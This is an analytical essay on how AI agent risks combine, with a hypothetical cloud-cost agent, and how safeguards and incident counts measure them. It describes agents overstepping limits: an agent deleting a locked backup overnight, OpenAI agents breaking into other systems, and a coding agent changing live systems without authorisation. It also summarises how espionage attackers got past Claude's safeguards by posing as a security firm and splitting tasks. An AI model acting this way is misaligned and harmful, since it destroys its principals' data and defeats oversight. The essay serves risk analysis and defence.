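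Auto mode became the default on some plans in August but remained optional for Enterprise customers, so Anthropic could compare how the rate of harmful actions changed in the two groups. Auto-approval is a poorer measure of trust after the switch, because many people will have it without having chosen it.

The most useful figure for agents on the public API would be the share of irreversible actions that a person checked beforehand. To measure it, Anthropic would have to link tool calls into sessions, and its customers would have to report any review done in their own systems.

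## Whether the risks grow and multiply as the causes combine

Better planning, more tools and continuous operation each make different accidents and attacks possible. The argument that agents become more dangerous as these causes combine has four steps:

1. Each cause adds harmful outcomes that an agent could bring about.
2. Some harmful outcomes need all three causes at once.
3. Safeguards do not improve as fast as the use of agents spreads.
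4. The expected harm from agents therefore rises with adoption.

The first two steps are only about what could happen, so the conclusion depends mostly on the third, which is also the hardest to check.

### An agent that cuts the cloud bill

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its cloud costs. One storage volume holds the company's only backup, but it looks like waste because nobody opens a backup until something goes wrong. To delete the volume, someone would have to switch off the job that updates it and then remove a lock. The cloud provider can restore deleted data for eight hours after deletion.

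The company could use any of four versions of the agent. Each one keeps the abilities of the version before it, and most of the harms:

| Version | What it does | Harms it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Suggests savings from a copy of the bill | Poor advice, such as renting too few machines for busy periods |
| With planning | Studies months of records and writes a 40-step plan | A mistake that nobody spots in a long plan, or "savings" that only move costs to another department |
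| With write access | Carries out the plan while an engineer watches | Shutting down a server that customers use, or signing a three-year contract for the wrong machines |
| Running overnight | Does the same with nobody present | Outages that last until morning, and deletions that become permanent |

The overnight version could destroy the backup before anyone noticed. It finds that nobody has opened the volume for a year, works out that a job and a lock are blocking the deletion, removes both, and deletes the volume at 11 p.m. By 7 a.m., two hours before the staff arrive, the provider can no longer restore it.

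This outcome needs all three causes, so taking away any one of them prevents it:

- Without planning, the agent tries to delete the volume, gets a refusal and moves on to something else.
- Without write access, it can only recommend the deletion. An employee might still follow the recommendation, but then a person has a chance to ask what the volume contains.
- If it runs only while the engineer is watching, the engineer sees the deletion and restores the volume the same day.

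The company can therefore choose the cheapest protection. It would probably let the agent resize machines but not delete storage, which gives up only part of the savings.

If the company hadn't locked the backup, even an agent that plans badly could delete it with one command.

### Possible harms and likely ones

One objection to the first step is that most of these outcomes aren't new. A careless employee with the same access could delete the backup, and companies have long run scripts that delete old files at night.

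Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, offer a way to tell an agent from a script. They name four characteristics that make a system more of an agent, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** people give it a goal without saying how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** it affects the world without a person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if designed to achieve a measurable objective.
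- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on one another over time.

A nightly script has a direct impact, but its programmer chose which files it deletes. The cloud-bill agent makes that choice itself.

An employee decides such things too, but usually for one company. Stein points out that many agents run on the same underlying model, so a flaw in that model affects all of them. In this respect agents do add an outcome, the same mistake in many places at once.

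A more serious objection is that the causes can also make harm less likely. Suppose 1% of overnight agents mistake the backup for waste, half of those get past the lock, and in 90% of those cases nobody notices in time. The chance of losing the backup is

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45%

Among 1,000 companies, four or five would lose their backups. Now suppose a better model is more skilled at getting past locks and succeeds 90% of the time, but mistakes the backup for waste only 0.1% of the time. The chance falls to

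0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.08%

The agent now plans better and has the same tools and hours, yet fewer than one company in 1,000 would lose its backup. The risks do multiply in this example, but one of the factors is the chance that the agent makes the mistake, and better planning reduces that chance. If the agent were trying to destroy the backup, whether by its own choice or under an attacker's control, better planning would only increase the danger.

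Averages can also hide the effect of shared models. If the 1,000 companies face independent chances of 0.45%, a year in which 20 lose their backups is almost impossible. If the mistake comes from a flawed update that they all install, none loses a backup in most years, but in a rare bad year they all do. The average is the same, but recovering from a thousand losses at once is much harder than recovering from five.

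### How many harms need all three causes

Few of the known incidents needed all three causes. Replit's agent deleted a database with a single command while its user was working with the agent, and most of the Binance theft used techniques that required no model. If most harm comes from one or two causes, a company that worries only about all three together will miss most of that harm.

The second step of the argument claims only that some outcomes need all three causes, which seems right. OpenAI's July 2026 incidents are a good example, since the agents had to plan attacks, reach other systems and work for days before anyone stopped them. How much this matters depends on how often the three causes occur together. Suppose 10% of agents plan well, 10% have powerful tools and 10% run unattended. Only 0.1% of agents have all three features if the features are independent, but 10% do if the same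 agents have every feature.

The true figure is probably well above the one that assumes independence, because businesses that trust an agent with a long project have reason to give it the tools it needs and stop watching every step. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, people were less often involved in complex tasks than in simple ones.

The most extreme outcome is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues think this would require capability, propensity and opportunity together. Planning contributes to capability, and tools and continuous operation contribute to opportunity, but none of the three supplies the propensity. An agent could therefore have all three and still pose little risk of this kind.

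Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, partly because agents couldn't operate autonomously for long enough. That reason has been weaker since July 2026, although OpenAI did regain control of its agents. Experts still disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

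Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented attack involving all three causes. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code to break into organisations. The company concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

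Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. In one example from Anthropic's full report, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the next stage.

According to Anthropic, each phase of the attack depended on three developments that it calls intelligence, agency and tools. Intelligence corresponds closely to better planning, and tools to tool integration. Agency, which means running in a loop with only occasional human input, corresponds more loosely to continuous operation. The agent kept its progress across sessions over several days, so nobody had to reconstruct the work when it resumed, but people still approved the most important steps.

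The agent also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It overstated what it had found, invented login details that didn't work, and presented public information as secret. The attackers had to check its results, as legitimate users do. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, at least with the models of the time.

Some outside security experts doubted that the attack was as autonomous or as new as Anthropic suggested, and complained that the company had published too little technical evidence for others to check. The day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its claim that the agent made thousands of requests per second. The agent had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second, which is still faster than any person could work.

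Without tools, the agent in this attack could only have given advice, and a much weaker model would probably have got stuck. Continuous operation seems to have made the campaign cheaper and larger, but it was probably not essential, because a state has plenty of skilled hackers who could have done the same work more slowly. For a small criminal group without such staff, continuous operation could determine whether an attack happens at all.

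The attackers got past Claude's training by claiming to work for a security firm and dividing the attack into tasks that each looked innocent. Continuous operation made the campaign cheap, but Anthropic eventually noticed the activity because it went on for so long.

### Whether safeguards keep pace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against the third step. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. They also expect it to spread most slowly where mistakes are most serious. Hospitals, for example, have good reason to be careful. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed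 antibiotics to treat the sepsis.

On this view, agents can be safe even if their models sometimes misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controls that engineers already use elsewhere, such as least privilege, reversible actions, and circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a set limit. Stock exchanges adopted new circuit breakers after the "flash crash" of 2010. In the cloud-bill example, a circuit breaker could stop the agent once it had deleted more than a set amount of data in an hour.

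The espionage campaign supports part of their case. They argue that a model often can't recognise misuse because the harm lies in how someone combines harmless tasks, and the attackers deceived Claude in this way. They propose strengthening the defences an attack has to get through, such as email filters and protection against stolen passwords, which work whether the attacker is a person or an agent.

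Narayanan and Kapoor also think that companies with poor safety records tend to lose customers or their licences. Their main example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber. This is limited evidence, because it covers only four companies in one industry and crashes are unusually easy to blame on the company responsible. They accept that this pressure didn't work for social media, where it is hard to prove what caused the harm. Harm from agents will probably be easy to trace in some cases and hard in others. A company whose agent loses its backup suffers the loss itself, but if the agent leaks customers' data, the customers may never learn where the leak came from.

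The main weakness in their case is that agents have spread fastest in software, which looks like a low-risk field but which most other fields depend on. A hospital that uses no agents can still depend on a cloud company that does. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) describes at least two outages at Amazon's cloud business, one of them lasting 13 hours, after a coding agent called Kiro changed live systems without authorisation. Amazon blamed user error, which could well be right, since someone gave the agent its permissions, but the disruption was the same either way.

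Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulation would be harder if people adopted AI faster than regulators could respond, and they call the speed of adoption a key measure to watch. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to them, objects that gradual effects may not stay gradual. This is a fair criticism of any forecast based on the early years, but it doesn't show that adoption will speed up in hospitals or power stations.

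In early 2023, Chan and colleagues doubted that failures would slow adoption much, because they thought hype and heavy investment would usually outweigh any reluctance companies had to use unreliable systems. The use of agents has since grown roughly as they expected, but agents have also become much more reliable, so adoption hasn't depended on hype alone.

Reliability may still be improving more slowly than ability. For this reason, a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others proposes measuring the two separately, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). An agent that completes 90% of its tasks might fail on the same 10% every time, or on a different 10% each week. A company can work around predictable failures much more easily than unpredictable ones.

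Bengio and colleagues found that safeguards had improved, but that no combination of methods made AI systems reliable enough for critical uses. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for more investment so that safety research keeps pace with AI's capabilities. This shows the researchers' concern but doesn't measure the gap between safety research and capabilities.

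In Anthropic's coding tests, the success rate of prompt injection attacks fell about fivefold from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5, while ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls grew 98-fold between January and August 2026. If attacks grow in line with use, it would take almost three successive fivefold reductions in the success rate to keep the number of successful attacks constant. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different companies and use in January may have been very low, but it shows how much safeguards have to improve to keep up when use grows this fast.

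The third step therefore looks plausible for software and doubtful for heavily regulated work. It could also stop being true fairly quickly, because a simple change to default permissions can protect millions of users at once.

### What incident counts can show

A rising number of incidents seems like the obvious evidence for the fourth step. But the number in a database depends on several things:

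reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share reported

Suppose agents do ten times as much work, each task is half as likely to cause an incident, and the share of incidents that people report doubles. The database then grows ten times as fast, although the real number of incidents has only risen fivefold and each task has become safer. A person deciding whether to use an agent should care about the risk per task, while a government deciding how much to spend on prevention should care about the total number of incidents.

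Good measures of agent use are hard to find. Stein's count of monthly downloads of public tool servers rose 175-fold between January 2025 and February 2026. If incidents had risen tenfold over the same period, incidents per download would have fallen by 94%. But downloads are a poor measure of how many actions agents take, so this fall would be weak evidence that agents had become safer. The number of irreversible actions would be a much better measure, but companies rarely publish it.

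Database labels can also mislead. Malpedia's entry for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), in its catalogue of malware research, links one threat group to Anthropic's November 2025 report and 37 to its September 2026 misuse report. This doesn't necessarily mean that misuse grew 37-fold in ten months, because the first report covers a single campaign, the second covers misuse more broadly, and Anthropic had also improved its detection methods.

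Incident counts also depend on what qualifies as an AI incident. The OECD's monitor includes the Amazon outages, in a summary written by AI, but under Amazon's explanation they would be an ordinary staff mistake. And a simple count gives a 13-hour outage the same weight as one person's deleted emails.

Other harms never enter a database because they have no single event to report. Chan and colleagues call these systemic and delayed harms, and give the example of a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed to higher rents across the United States. Each increase might look reasonable to the landlord and tenant involved, and the harm appears only when someone adds up the increases. Agents that set prices for thousands of shops could have a similar effect. Chan and colleagues also worry that people will gradually lose the power to decide together how to run their communities, which would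 be even harder to measure.

The databases show that agents have caused real damage, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute reports that AI safety incidents now affect millions of users. That figure covers AI in general, and it doesn't show whether the risk per user is rising. Bengio and colleagues likewise found that crimes involving AI were well documented but that systematic data on how common or severe they were was limited.

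Predictions of harm from AI have also been unreliable. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay, notes that widely predicted harms such as election manipulation had not occurred, while the harm that flattering chatbots did to some people surprised most observers. A long list of possible agent failures is therefore a weak guide to which ones will happen.

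Total harm from agents has almost certainly risen since 2024, because hardly anyone used them then. Harm from any useful machine that sometimes fails would also rise as more people used it. Incident counts can't show whether the average task becomes more dangerous as the causes combine.

### Whether to stop short of full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reach the strongest practical conclusion in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They describe five levels of AI system, from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to one that writes and runs new code. People give up more control at each level. They examine how this affects values such as privacy, safety and accuracy, and find that many of the risks grow with autonomy. They see no clear benefit in the highest level and recommend systems that leave people some control.

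In 1980, American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews prepared for war before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The case is a good argument for keeping people in charge of decisions that could kill millions, but it is less helpful for deciding whether an agent may do routine tasks, such as resizing a server at night.

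Their review is also an ethical analysis of research and marketing material, so it can't show how quickly harm rises from one level to the next. The top level, full autonomy, is also hard to define. Mitchell and colleagues use it for systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. Coding agents such as Claude Code routinely write and run code, usually within some limits, so whether they are fully autonomous depends on how well those limits hold. The cloud-bill agent could destroy the backup with an ordinary deletion tool, without writing any code.

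OpenAI's July 2026 incidents support the worry behind the proposal but also show a problem with it. The agents broke into Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and colleagues worked when they wrote the paper. But a rule against building fully autonomous agents wouldn't have stopped OpenAI, which believed it was testing isolated ones. Mitchell and colleagues also call for ways to verify that agents stay within their limits, which would have been more useful here.

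Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to stay in control, but they think that requiring approval for every action usually fails. Either the person approves actions without checking them, or a competitor with fewer checks wins the business. The low rate at which people catch dangerous commands, especially after approving many safe ones, supports this criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer monitoring, and limits that people set in advance.

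The two positions are closer in practice than their titles suggest, since both allow agents considerable freedom within firm limits. In the cloud bill example, an agent that resizes machines all night but leaves every deletion until morning could fit either position, because an engineer can reverse a resize in minutes.
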